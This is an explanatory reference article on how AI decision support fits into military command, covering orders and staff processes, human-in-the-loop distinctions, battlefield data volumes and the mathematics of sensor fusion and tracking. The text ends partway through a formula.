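# AI decision support in battlefield command: from sensor data to orders

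## How commanders turn information into orders

AI decision support in battlefield command is the use of artificial intelligence to organise military information or propose actions for a person who then decides what a force will do. The software gathers reports from soldiers, drones, radars and satellites, places them on a shared map, ranks what seems urgent and, in some newer systems, drafts plans. It supports command and control, the much older system of authority and arrangements by which a commander directs forces, but has no authority of its own. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) adopts the US military dictionary's definition of command and control, which places that authority with "a properly designated commander".

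A commander usually works with a staff, the officers and soldiers who collect information, give advice and write out the commander's decisions, but who do not share the commander's responsibility. Under the US Army's *Staff Officers Field Manual* (1940), the commander alone answers for everything the unit does or fails to do, and cannot pass this responsibility on to the staff. An officer's account of today's "battlegroup" (a mixed force of roughly 600 to 1,200 troops), published on the Australian Army's professional-education site, The Cove, also holds the commander finally accountable.

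### Levels of command

Armies consist of units inside larger units, each with one person in charge. The figures below are for the US Army and come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), which relies largely on the Congressional Budget Office.

| Level | Approximate size | Who leads it |
|---|---|---|
| Squad | 4–12 | Sergeant |
| Platoon | 16–50 | Lieutenant |
| Company | 60–200 | Captain |
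| Battalion | 400–1,000 | Lieutenant colonel |
| Brigade combat team | 4,000–4,700 | Colonel |
| Division | 12,000–16,000 | Major general |
| Corps | 40,000–100,000 | Lieutenant general |
| Theatre army | 100,000–300,000 | General |

A theatre is the whole region in which a campaign takes place. Unit names vary by type and service. For example, an artillery company is called a battery, and the Marine equivalent of an Army corps is an expeditionary force.

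Reports travel up this ladder and orders travel down it, normally from one commander to the commander directly below. Each headquarters narrows the orders it receives, so a general's decision to hold a river becomes, several headquarters later, a sergeant's task of watching one bridge. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Combat Orders Foundations*, a handout for new officers, requires leaders to know the plan two levels above their own, so that the small task still fits the large one.

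### A vehicle near a bridge

Suppose a battalion is holding the river, and at dawn one of its patrols sees a vehicle stop among trees near the bridge. Marines report six things about an enemy, using the acronym SALUTE: size, activity, location, unit, time and equipment. The patrol leader therefore radios in one vehicle, stationary, at a particular grid reference, unit unknown, seen at 05:40, with a tall antenna and no visible gun.

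The report passes through platoon and company to battalion headquarters. The headquarters is probably modest. The Cove describes ten to fifteen specialists on folding chairs, in tents or the rooms of a building, with radios, toughened laptops and a generator. One of them logs the report and puts a symbol on the map. The symbol shows where the vehicle was at 05:40, though it may have moved by 06:30, and does not record the patrol leader's doubt about a shape seen half a kilometre away in the mist.

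Next the intelligence officer has to judge what the vehicle means. A tall antenna could belong to a command post, a scouting party or a lost radio truck. The officer compares the sighting with other reports and with what the staff know of the enemy's habits. The U.S. Marine Corps teaches its officers to separate facts from estimates at this point. The enemy's size, activity and location count as facts. Whether the enemy will defend, reinforce, attack, withdraw or delay is an estimate, and the enemy's "most likely course of action" is the commander's prediction. In this case the intelligence officer concludes, from one sighting and a good deal of experience, that the enemy is scouting the bridge for a crossing that night.

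Planners then develop courses of action, each a proposed plan of who does what, where, when and with what. They might suggest sending the reserve company to the bridge, shelling the trees, or keeping watch and holding the reserve back. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older staff manual, has seven steps for this work:

1. receive the mission
2. analyse the mission
3. develop courses of action
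4. analyse each course of action
5. compare them
6. obtain the commander's approval
7. produce the order

In the fourth step, called wargaming, the staff play each plan through against the enemy's likely responses. They might find that putting a company at the bridge leaves a ford upstream unguarded.

The commander may approve an option, change it or send the planners back to work. Suppose she sends the reserve company. At 09:00 its captain reports that his soldiers hold the bridge and that the trees are empty. The intelligence officer now has to revise the estimate, and the planners may have to revise the plan. The US Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) describes this as a continuous cycle of planning, preparing, executing and assessing. Another common description is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised. Simonetti and Tripodi expected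 automation to speed up observing, orienting and acting, but deciding to still need a person's judgement.

A battalion may complete the cycle in hours. A division runs it on a daily schedule, and one staff cell controls the current fight while another prepares the next and a third plans the one after that. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a paper on large-scale combat operations for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, matches the day's meetings to the planning steps. An update briefing re-examines the situation, a working group develops options, the commanding general approves one at another briefing, the staff issue an amending order, and an assessment group reports how the fight is changing.

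Staffs are short of time at every stage of planning. The long-range planning cell has nine authorised posts, none for a specialist in protection or in command and control. It needs about two days to complete every step, so it cannot start afresh each morning. Observers at division exercises typically saw staffs go from developing a plan straight to choosing targets, without wargaming the plan. They also saw one cell hand its work to the next by dropping files in a folder; Harrell recommends a fifteen-minute talk over a map instead. The observers also found that division staffs struggle to fill their planning cells. The paper contains no counts, so these observations are trainers' impressions. Software that drafts or tests plans would look attractive to staffs this short of people and time.

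### Orders, recommendations and alerts

An order is a direction that a subordinate has a duty to carry out. The U.S. Marine Corps distinguishes an order, which leaves the recipient some discretion over the details, from a command, which leaves none.

The operation order is the full version of a combat order. Nearly all US and NATO combat orders follow at least part of a five-paragraph format: situation, mission, execution, administration and logistics, and command and signal (who is in charge and how units communicate). An operation order can be spoken or written, and can be as short as a page or as thick as a telephone book.

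A warning order goes out earlier, during planning, so that units can begin to prepare. According to *Classes Of Orders*, a training text for US Army chaplains' teams, recipients may use it to plan but may not start the operation unless the order expressly authorises them to. A fragmentary order amends an operation order already in force and covers only what has changed. Once the captain finds the trees empty, the battalion would send a fragmentary order that describes the new enemy situation and marks the parts that still apply "no changes". A soldier who never received the original order would understand little of it, because those parts are not repeated.

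Issuing an order quickly can matter more than polishing it. George Marshall, later the US Army's chief of staff, reviewed American orders from the First World War and found that many exemplary orders had reached the troops too late to affect what they did, while cruder instructions that arrived in time had served their purpose.

Alerts and recommendations do not oblige anyone to act. An alert draws attention to something, such as a vehicle that has stopped near a bridge, and a recommendation proposes a response, such as sending the reserve company. The captain of that company can read both and properly stay where he is. He must move if the battalion commander orders it, even if the order repeats the recommendation word for word, because the order carries the commander's authority. A captain who receives a message by radio can judge its authority only by who sent it and what form it takes.

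The duty has limits in practice, because orders go out of date. The *Staff Officers Field Manual* required a subordinate commander to tell his superior if he found an order impracticable in an emergency or after the situation changed. If he could not reach his superior, he was to use his own judgement, in line with the superior's policy, and report as soon as he could. The arrangement depends on a superior who can hear an objection and change the order.

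### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision support system is software that organises information or proposes actions for a person who decides. It can help at almost every stage of the bridge example, from plotting the vehicle to comparing the plans. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself after someone activates it. If a decision support system labels a tractor as a rocket launcher, an officer has at least a chance to notice before anyone fires, whereas the same error in an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that critics should name the type of system they mean, because an objection to one type of military AI does not always apply to another.

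The border between the two can wear thin. Some decision support systems nominate targets, and an officer who approves each nomination at a glance adds little to the process. Hence a second vocabulary, which describes how far a person takes part in a given step:

- **Human in the loop:** nothing happens until a person approves it. An artillery computer works out the angle and the charge, but the crew fires only when someone gives the order.
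- **Human on the loop:** the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. A warship's close-defence gun in automatic mode fires at incoming missiles while an operator watches, ready to halt it.
- **Human out of the loop:** the system acts with no person able to approve or stop it at that moment. An anti-tank mine explodes under whatever heavy vehicle drives over it.

Authors use these labels inconsistently. The article on The Cove describes the commander as "on the loop", but its imagined AI assistant only advises and the commander makes every decision, so the commander is "in the loop" by the definitions above. It is safer to ask what happens if the person does nothing than to rely on the label.

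The labels "on the loop" and "out of the loop" also apply to software that controls no weapon. When software produces and sends an order without human review, the headquarters is on the loop if a supervisor can still cancel the order and out of the loop otherwise, even if a person carries it out.

Descriptions of these systems often use three AI terms. A computer-vision model finds and labels objects in images or video. A language model learns from very large amounts of text to generate new text, such as a summary or a draft order. An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that works towards a goal in steps, such as searching a database, checking a route and drafting a message. At the bridge, a vision model might pick out the vehicle in drone video, a language model might condense the night's reports for the intelligence officer, and an agent might assemble those reports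 and draft a plan for the reserve company.

### From Napoleon's staff to connected sensors

The structure of military staffs has changed slowly. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, an article by a scholar who is also a US Army reserve officer, says Napoleon would recognise the structure of a modern staff but be surprised by its size. Headquarters have grown with the flow of information, and the author argues that adding people now brings smaller gains and more coordination work. Large command posts also give off radio signals and make good targets for artillery, missiles and drones. The author proposes, and predicts, smaller staffs with AI agents.

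Between the world wars, radio and radar let commanders work from farther away. Headquarters used radio to send orders to moving units and share information with them, while radar helped them watch the battlefield. Decision support software followed in the 1970s. Wood and colleagues describe early systems as intricate decision trees, which are branching sets of questions, and say developers gradually added specialist knowledge to them. With machine learning, developers later moved from writing rules by hand to training systems on data.

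In the 1990s, US military thinkers adopted network-centric warfare, the idea that forces fight better when a network connects their sensors, commanders and soldiers. A shared picture of the battlefield could speed up decisions at every level. But Simonetti and Tripodi warn that a general who can watch a platoon in real time may start to direct its movements personally. That would undermine mission command, the doctrine that a commander states the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it. Simonetti and Tripodi base this argument on doctrine and history, not on measurements of how commanders with such networks behave.

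By the 2010s drones were producing more video than analysts could watch. On 26 April 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work signed the memorandum that founded Project Maven, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). The project's first task was to help analysts process drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State group, using computer vision to detect and classify objects and raise alerts. The memorandum called for data labelling, computing power and the integration of the new software into existing military programmes in 90-day sprints. Breaking Defense (2017) stressed at the launch that the project was for sorting video and had nothing to do with launching weapons.

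Maven began with a team of six, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and a Department of Defense news article said its immediate focus was 38 classes of object. The Bulletin also reported that the technology was soon in use against the Islamic State group and that intelligence users praised it strongly, but their praise does not measure how often the software mislabelled objects. The project later led to the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled map, intelligence and targeting platform, which Palantir builds.

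More widely, the US Department of Defense aims to connect the sensors and forces of the US services and their allies through Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). "Joint" refers to the services, "combined" to allies, and "all-domain" to land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. A Navy radar or an allied drone could then inform an Army commander's decision within moments. CJADC2 is not a single system, and many separate programmes contribute to it.

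## How much data each soldier now produces

Connecting every sensor to a commander would mean moving a lot of data, and published claims about how much often confuse three quantities. The number of data items is how many separate values a system holds at one moment, such as a soldier's position or the charge in a radio battery. The update rate is how often new values arrive. The volume transmitted is the number of bytes sent over a radio link. A helmet camera adds only one item to a soldier's record, but its video can take more bytes to send than all the other items combined.

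### A company of 120 soldiers

A hypothetical company of 120 soldiers tracks 20 data items for each soldier, including position, heart rate, rounds left, battery charge and radio signal. Its system holds 120 × 20 = 2,400 current values. If every value updates once a minute, the system receives 2,400 × 60 = 144,000 updates an hour, or 40 a second.

If the values updated every ten minutes instead, the system would still hold 2,400 of them but would receive only 14,400 updates an hour. Many updates would repeat the previous value, such as the ammunition count of a sleeping soldier, so the software could save capacity by sending only the changes.

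No officer could read 144,000 updates an hour, but they take up little space. If each update takes 100 bytes, to cover the value, the time, the soldier's identity and some overhead, the whole company sends 14.4 megabytes an hour, about as much as a few phone photographs.

Video and other raw sensor data take up far more space than status updates. The Modern War Institute at West Point published a fictional account of a future command post guarded by robot dogs. Each robot sends 288 kilobytes an hour while nothing happens and 720 gigabytes an hour, 2.5 million times as much, when it detects a possible human nearby. In one hour of alarm, a single robot would produce as much data as the imaginary company's status updates over more than five years. The two writers worked for Scale AI, which has a government AI business, and they give no source for their numbers.

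### What armies record about a soldier

Not long ago, few of those 20 items existed as data. Skinner (2019), in *The Integrated Digital Soldier System*, described Australian soldiers who could share what they saw only by speaking over the radio. They or their direct superiors reported on their health. A platoon had a small drone, but only its operator could see the picture. The evidence for what armies record now varies a good deal from item to item:

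- Position data is in use. US tanks and Humvees already shared their locations by satellite in the Iraq war, and an official quoted in Route Fifty's *Army's next quest* (2003) said new data spread through the system within four seconds. Soldiers' handheld devices now feed similar maps. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, published an account of a map that keeps a soldier's last known location after the connection drops. In January 2026 the U.S. Army photographed soldiers using ATAK, an Android map application, during the exercise Ivy Sting 4.
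- Radio status is in use to a limited extent, because software has to register that a device has gone silent before it can mark a location as the last known one.
- Health sensors are on trial. By March 2024 researchers had measured more than 14,000 soldiers and Marines, according to South (2024), in *Wearable device helps predict heat illness during intense training*. Medical teams could also view digital records of casualty treatment during Operation Lethal Eagle, an exercise that the U.S. Army's *CECOM ASIC advances MEDLOG visibility with BATDOK-J integration* describes. Australia was developing a soldier-worn recorder with an emergency beacon in 2017, as Peck reported in *Australia is developing a 'fight recorder'* (2017), but Skinner did not list one among soldiers' equipment two years later.
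- Ammunition and battery charge are still proposals for the individual soldier. Skinner pointed to a video game that shows a player's health, ammunition and remaining power, and argued for a heads-up display in combat. For whole units, the US Army was developing a set of applications called Project Odin, which monitors fuel, maintenance and ammunition, according to the U.S. Army's *Army researchers turn battlefield data into decision dominance tool for NGC2* (2025).
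- Weapon sights and cameras have the weakest evidence. Fox News' *New Army AI technology accelerates multi target attacks* includes a claim that AI can gather target information from sights and night-vision sensors for individual soldiers. That is a claim about what the technology can do, and it does not show that any army has issued it.

### Counts from earlier wars

No army appears to have published war-by-war counts of the data items it tracked per soldier or unit. The closest substitute is a short table in Government Executive's *Information Explosion* (2002), which shows how many words a minute the military could transmit.

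| Conflict | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| First World War | 30 |
| Second World War | 60 |
| Vietnam War | 100 |
| Gulf War | 192,000 |
| "Future war" in 2010 (forecast) | 1.5 trillion |

The magazine cites no source for its figures. They jump after Vietnam, which suggests that the early figures describe a single telegraph or teleprinter link and the later ones describe something larger.

The forecast also turned out to be far too high. At six characters a word and eight bits a character, 1.5 trillion words a minute is 1.2 terabits a second. *Information Warfare* (2010), published by the military commentary site StrategyPage, put the capacity available to US troops in the Middle East and Afghanistan at nearly 10 gigabits a second, less than a hundredth of the forecast.

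StrategyPage's historical figures are questionable. It reported a roughly 200-fold rise from 46 megabits a second in late 2001 but named no source. For the 1991 Gulf War, its *Space* (2008) equated 1,300 simultaneous phone calls with 100 megabits a second, while its *Electronic Weapons* (2015) equated the same number with 12 megabits a second. The writers may have assumed different data rates per call.

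The sources agree that capacity grew enormously and that video used much of it. According to *Video, PowerPoint Clog Military Airwaves* (2003), the typical American soldier overseas had hundreds of times as much bandwidth as soldiers had in the first Gulf War, but troops still ran short. Steven Aftergood, an analyst with the Federation of American Scientists, said streaming video used the most. The number of data items per soldier has almost certainly risen too, because a soldier who reports only by voice produces very few. But transmission figures don't measure how fast that number rose.

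### The Australian estimate

The most specific figure for a small unit comes from an opinion article on The Cove. Its author imagines a section of eight soldiers supported by several autonomous air and ground vehicles. Each soldier has live video or a multispectral sensor, which records several bands of light, including some invisible to the eye. The author estimates that this section could generate 75 megabytes a second, or 270 gigabytes an hour and about 6.5 terabytes a day.

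The daily total assumes that every sensor runs at its full rate for 24 hours. The author cites no measurement and does not say how many vehicles there are or how much data each device contributes. One reader replied that the Army, outside some key capabilities, directly collects only limited amounts of such raw data. The Modern War Institute's robot dog alone would produce nearly three times as much data as the whole Australian section, so these estimates depend heavily on assumptions about the sensors.

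The estimate is a rough guess, but it shows how far raw data could exceed radio capacity. An eight-soldier section producing 75 megabytes a second would need 600 megabits a second of capacity to send it all. Seventeen such sections, or 136 soldiers, would have filled the capacity that StrategyPage reported for US troops across the Middle East and Afghanistan in 2010.

### Why most data stays near the soldier

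Battlefield data is growing faster than the capacity to move it, Watling (2023) writes in *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI. Adding radios alone does not solve the problem. Joe and Porche (2004) warned in *Future Army Bandwidth Needs and Capabilities* that networks scale badly as more users join, and expected demand to keep exceeding supply. In a mobile ad hoc network, every radio also relays its neighbours' messages, so data can travel around a hill, but the network becomes more likely to fail as it grows. Watling recommends such networks for a company and its attached specialists, and would connect the rest of the force by other means.

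Someone therefore has to decide what to send first. Watling would send data on an incoming missile immediately and let a routine situation report wait for spare capacity. Some data doesn't have to be sent by radio. An F-35 fighter generates far more than it can relay in flight, and its operators can collect much of the rest after it lands. In the Modern War Institute's story, supply vehicles carry some of the robots' recordings on storage devices.

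Batteries also limit how much data soldiers can send, because soldiers can carry only so much power and sending large amounts of data over a distance uses a lot of it. Relaying data for others uses more. If a brigade headquarters wants live video from a scout and the signal passes through a platoon's radios, the platoon's batteries run down sending video that its own soldiers never see. If those radios lose power, the video and the platoon's position reports both stop. Watling concludes that fast, high-volume links demand too much power for most small units.

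The US Army has already struggled with the weight of communications equipment. In the late 1990s it planned to turn every soldier into a communications node. Independent analysts told the Center for Public Integrity (2012) that the Army had chosen heavier, more complex devices when it needed lighter radios and a simpler network.

Transmitting also helps the enemy find the sender. On an ordinary company radio net, the pattern of sending and receiving can reveal the command post and the support weapons. An ad hoc network spreads many small transmissions over a wide area, so no single radio stands out, but its radios have to keep transmitting, which uses power. Large command posts face the same danger, and Skinner warned that digital systems had made Australian brigade headquarters bigger and increased their demand for power.

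A unit may also stop transmitting in order to hide. Its symbols then stay on the map at their last reported positions while the soldiers move on. Watling argues that commanders need to know when this has happened, because otherwise they may find out only when events on the ground contradict the map.

The usual remedy is edge processing, which means analysing data on or near the device that collected it. The device can then send a grid reference, an object type and a time instead of a video. Watling calls this a tiny volume of data, and a similar message at fixed intervals could report a soldier's own position. During exercise Ivy Mass in May 2026, some US Army vehicles carried their own computers so that applications could keep working over weak or broken links, according to the Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*.

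Edge processing also leaves headquarters with less evidence. In the bridge example, battalion headquarters would receive a symbol for a radio truck at 05:40 and no video. If the device had mistaken a tractor for a truck, the staff would have no picture to check. They could ask for the video if something made them suspicious, but they would receive it only if the link could carry it.

### More data than analysts can read

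The data that does get through can still overwhelm the people who receive it. Skinner repeats a claim, published under a pseudonym in *The British Army Review* in 2011, that deployed British headquarters produced a terabyte of written orders and reports every month. The same source claimed that a man in one headquarters in Afghanistan took nine days to read one day's chat messages and emails, without opening the attachments. Skinner warns that he could not verify either claim. An enemy can also cause an overload on purpose. According to the article on The Cove, Russia overwhelmed a Ukrainian system in 2014 by sending it more data than it could process.

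Imagery creates an even larger backlog. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes the remark. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year. This is the company's estimate for its own satellites, and most of the images may contain nothing a commander needs.

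Analysts also lose time gathering data before they can analyse it. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in a March 2026 interview that before such software, analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and about 3 percent analysing it. Cukor was speaking loosely from his own experience, and CSIS cites no time study to support the figure. His complaint is plausible, though, because analysts had to consult several disconnected systems and sometimes compare printouts from terminals in different places. The Maven Smart System now combines many sources on one map, including 179 at one US command in 2024.

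Myers (2026) reported in *The Army wants its units to use more data* that many US Army units lack the structure to use more data. Better software may not help a unit that has nobody to use it. Army and industry speakers suggested that AI might help move intelligence more quickly between levels of command.

US Army officers made a stronger case for automation after Dynamic Front 2026, an artillery and missile exercise with soldiers from 23 nations at nine training areas in five countries. To share targets, the participants first had to join six national networks, each with its own security rules. In Wright's *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter* (2026), the Army's transcript of a press conference, Colonel Jeff Pickler said that forces were "drowning in data" and that processing 1,500 targets a day was "beyond the human scope". That rate averages one target every 58 seconds. Data on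 these targets would come from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors as well as from soldiers.

Army Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1500 targets daily* (2026) described 1,500 targets a day as a projection informed by the war in Ukraine. In the transcript, however, Brigadier General Carpenter set that number as a goal, to give NATO dominance over an enemy. He drew on Ukraine for a different figure, the 600 to 1,200 missiles and drones that his forces should be able to intercept each day. The 1,500 figure is therefore better evidence of how many targets the Army wants to attack than of how much data a war in Europe would produce.

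Pickler's unit was building its own AI system to process the targets, and people still checked several of its steps. He wanted the system to agree with a room of analysts on 90 to 95 percent of targets. At 1,500 targets a day, that would leave 75 to 150 disagreements to resolve, and the analysts and the software could still both be wrong about a target they agreed on.

It is unclear how much the system did at Dynamic Front. Defense Daily's *Army Worked With 'In-House' AI Tools At European Exercise* reported that the Army worked with the tools there, but Pickler described them as "still in beta" and did not clearly say they had processed the exercise's targets. He intended to validate the system at the next year's exercise and have many of its processes fully automated by then.

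## How sensor reports are combined into one picture

A system that handles 1,500 targets a day first has to work out how many separate objects its reports describe. Ten reports of a rocket launcher could mean ten launchers, or one launcher that ten people saw. Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is where. Its main product is the track, a running estimate of one object's position, movement and identity. Tracks feed the common operational picture, the shared map a headquarters uses to follow friendly forces, enemy forces and civilians.

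Engineers often describe fusion with the JDL model, named after the Joint Directors of Laboratories. The organization's data fusion subgroup, made up of experts and US government representatives, drew it up in the late 1980s. In a 2023 retrospective in *Perspectives On Information Fusion*, the magazine of the International Society of Information Fusion, several of the model's developers define data fusion as "the process of combining data to estimate entity states". Their revised model has five levels.

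| Level | What the system estimates | Example near the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signals and features | A patch of warm pixels in drone video is an engine |
| 1 | Individual objects | One vehicle is heading for the bridge |
| 2 | Relationships and situations | The vehicle and two others form a scouting party |
| 3 | Likely events and outcomes | The party will arrive before the reserve company |
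| 4 | The system's own performance | The radar's bearings are one degree off |

Staff need not work through the levels in numerical order. Knowing that a scouting party is nearby (Level 2) can help them identify a blurred vehicle (Level 1). The model's developers say they "made it up", and the labels vary. *Reclassifying Fusion*, a preprint, counts at least ten naming schemes still in use, and "Level 2" can mean assessing a situation in one and merging features or decisions in another. An army that orders "Level 2 fusion" from a supplier should therefore specify which outputs it wants.

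### Formats, clocks and coordinates

Suppose a drone, a ground radar and a patrol all report the same vehicle on a road. The drone sends latitude and longitude, the radar sends a distance and a bearing from its own mast, and the patrol radios in a grid reference. The software first converts all three reports to one format, with the same units and the same fields for time, place, source and likely error.

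The software then aligns the sensors' clocks. A vehicle at 54 km/h covers 15 metres a second, so two sensors whose clocks differ by two seconds will report positions 30 metres apart. Sensors also produce updates at different rates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a small drone that looks for objects in its camera images about 30 times a second but updates its 3D map only about twice a second. To compare reports made at different times, the software uses the vehicle's estimated speed to adjust the reported positions to the same moment.

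Coordinates also need checking. Magnetic north differs from the north of a map grid, and a one-degree error in bearing shifts the reported position of a vehicle 3 km away about 52 metres to the side. A drone calculates a vehicle's position from its own position and the angle of its camera, so an error in either affects every vehicle it reports. Crews can catch these errors by pointing the sensor at a landmark whose position they know.

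### Deciding which reports concern the same object

The drone now puts a vehicle 1,000 metres along the road from the crossroads, with a standard error of 20 metres. The radar puts a vehicle at 1,030 metres, with a standard error of 40 metres. A standard error is the typical size of a measurement's error. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of measurements fall within one standard error of the true position and about 95 percent within two.

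The two standard errors combine to √(20² + 40²), or about 45 metres. The reports are only 30 metres apart, so they are compatible, but they could still describe two vehicles. Tracking software usually accepts any report within a set distance of the track, called the gate. A gate of three standard errors would extend 134 metres on each side. If the vehicle belonged to a convoy with 50 metres between vehicles, the two vehicles ahead of it and the two behind would also fall within the gate.

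The software can weight every report inside the gate by how well it fits the track, rather than picking one match. This method is called probabilistic data association. Suppose one report lies 30 metres from the expected position, another lies 60 metres away, and the combined error is 45 metres. If one of the two reports must be right, the nearer one gets about 66 percent of the weight and the farther one 34 percent.

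Air traffic controllers have relied on such methods for decades. Blom, Yang and Bar-Shalom write in the ISIF magazine that radar reports on aircraft can be false, lack an identity or carry the wrong one, and that a stray report can look like a sudden turn. Their method runs several models of motion side by side, such as steady flight, a change of speed, a left turn and a right turn, and gives more weight to whichever fits the reports best. ARTAS, a European tracking system that grew out of this work, now serves air traffic centres in 43 states. Its success is good evidence for the mathematics, but it tracks airliners, whose crews try to be seen, whereas enemy crews try to hide their vehicles.

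### Updating the track

If the two reports do concern one vehicle, the software averages them and gives more weight to the more precise one. The standard method weights each report by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard error. The drone's variance is 400 and the radar's is 1,600, so the drone counts four times as much:

position = (1,000 ÷ 400 + 1,030 ÷ 1,600) ÷ (1 ÷ 400 + 1 ÷ 1,600) = 1,006 m

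standard error = √[1 ÷ (1 ÷ 400 + 1 ÷ 1,600)] ≈ 18 m

The combined estimate is slightly better than the drone's alone, but only if the radar's errors are independent of the drone's and both error figures use the same measure. If the radar's maker wrote "40 m" for the distance that contains 95 percent of errors, the radar's standard error is about 20 metres, and the correct estimate is 1,015 metres.

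A moving vehicle needs an estimate that moves with it. The Kalman filter, the classic method, predicts where the object should be and then corrects the prediction with each new report. In one dimension its steps are:

- **Predict:** x⁻ = x + v × t and P⁻ = P + Q
- **Weigh:** K = P⁻ ÷ (P⁻ + R)
- **Correct:** x = x⁻ + K × (z − x⁻) and P = (1 − K) × P⁻

Here x is the estimated position, v is the speed, t is the time since the last update, and P is the variance of the estimate. Q is the extra variance from not knowing exactly how the object moved. z is the new report and R is its variance. The minus sign marks a prediction, and K is the share of the gap between report and prediction that the filter adds to the prediction.

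Suppose the vehicle moves towards the bridge at 5 metres a second, and the speed estimate has a standard error of 2 metres a second. Ten seconds later the filter predicts a position of 1,006 + 50 = 1,056 metres. The uncertain speed adds 20² = 400 to the variance, which rises from 320 to 720, and the standard error rises from 18 to 27 metres. The drone then reports the vehicle at 1,070 metres, again with a standard error of 20 metres. K is 720 ÷ 1,120, or 0.64, which moves the estimate to 1,065 metres and reduces its standard error to 16 metres. A full filter would also correct the speed and work in two or three dimensions.

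The Kalman filter suits errors that follow a bell curve. If a vehicle reaches a fork and no sensor detects which road it takes, the filter's single bell curve may centre on the field between the roads. A particle filter keeps thousands of guesses about the vehicle's position, some on each road, and drops those that fit new reports badly. Maskell, writing in the ISIF magazine, thinks the extra computing is often not worthwhile where the simpler method fits well, but says particle filters can solve problems that other methods cannot, such as some kinds of navigation without GPS.

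### Estimating identity

Position says nothing about what the vehicle is. Suppose that one vehicle in ten in the area is a rocket launcher. This 10 percent is the prior, the probability before the new evidence arrives. The drone's vision model flags 90 percent of launchers, and also wrongly flags 5 percent of other vehicles. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged vehicle is a launcher:

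P(launcher given flag) = (0.90 × 0.10) ÷ (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 67 percent

For example, in a group of 1,000 vehicles that includes 100 launchers, the model flags 90 launchers and 45 other vehicles, so about 67 percent of the flagged vehicles are launchers. Labeling a flagged vehicle "90 percent" on the map would overstate the chance that it is a launcher, because 90 percent is the share of launchers that the model flags.

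Suppose a second sensor with the same error rates, but independent errors, also flags the vehicle. It would flag 81 of the 90 launchers but only about 2 of the 45 false alarms, so the probability that the vehicle is a launcher rises to 97 percent. If the second report is just a copy of the first, the probability stays at 67 percent, because the copy would have arrived whether or not the first report was right.

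The prior deserves as much scrutiny as the sensor. If only one vehicle in a hundred were a launcher, a vehicle flagged once would have just a 15 percent chance of being one. The prior normally comes from intelligence staff or past data. Two headquarters with different priors can reach different conclusions from the same video.

### Linking the track to other records

The system can now link the track to earlier sightings, intercepted radio signals or a list of enemy units. Each link is an estimate. If staff match the vehicle's radio to an enemy scout battalion, the vehicle's record takes on everything in the battalion's file, including any mistakes.

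Much of the work of combining sensor reports is still manual. In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) write that one system typically classifies a target, another estimates its position, and an operator has to put the results together. They propose that AI agents do this for the Brazilian armed forces and attach a chain of evidence to each threat estimate. They have not built a prototype, but suggest measuring how many of a future prototype's recommendations come with a complete chain back to their sources. With such a chain, an analyst could see when two supposedly separate sources rely on the same sighting.

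### Double counting

Double counting happens when the system treats one observation as several. In the launcher example, a copied report would raise the probability from 67 to 97 percent without any new information, and a second copy would raise it above 99 percent. Reports are easily duplicated. A drone operator might type a sighting into a chat, a company might repeat it by radio, and an intelligence cell might include it in a summary. Headquarters then has three reports of the same sighting, with different wording and perhaps different times.

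Copied data can also return to its sender as part of another report. Suppose headquarters sends the drone's estimate (1,000 metres, error 20) to the radar station. The station combines it with its own measurement and returns the correct result of 1,006 metres, with an error of 18. If headquarters treats this as independent of the drone report it already holds, it gets 1,003 metres with an error of 13. The position has barely changed, but the stated error is now too small, so the system might reject a good report from another sensor as incompatible.

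Many reports, such as those from two consecutive frames of the same video, are neither copies nor independent. A shadow that caused a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another in the next. If the second frame repeats 95 percent of the correct flags and 60 percent of the false alarms, the probability of a launcher rises from 67 to 76 percent, far short of the 97 percent that independent reports would give. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists other causes of dependence between drones' estimates: shared starting assumptions, overlapping views, the same model of motion, and information that one drone relays to another.

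The typical symptom is that the system grows more confident without any new observation. Staff can also compare its predictions with later reports. If its error figures are right, about 95 percent of new reports should fall within two combined standard errors of the prediction. If only 70 percent do, the system is overconfident, though a clock error or an underestimate of the sensor's error could produce the same result.

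The best remedy is to give every original observation a permanent identifier that stays attached through every copy and summary. When the system knows what two estimates have in common, it can subtract the shared part. This is simple to do using precision, which is one over the variance. The radar station's combined estimate has a precision of 1/320. Headquarters subtracts the 1/400 that came from the drone and is left with 1/1,600, the radar's own contribution. Chong, Govaers and Koch describe a general version of this method in the ISIF magazine and say it performs well even when some of its assumptions fail.

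Often nobody knows how much two reports have in common. Covariance intersection is a method for this case. It combines two estimates, x₁ and x₂, with variances P₁ and P₂, as follows:

1 ÷ P = w ÷ P₁ + (1 − w) ÷ P₂

x = P × [w × x₁ ÷ P₁ + (1 − w) × x₂ ÷ P₂]

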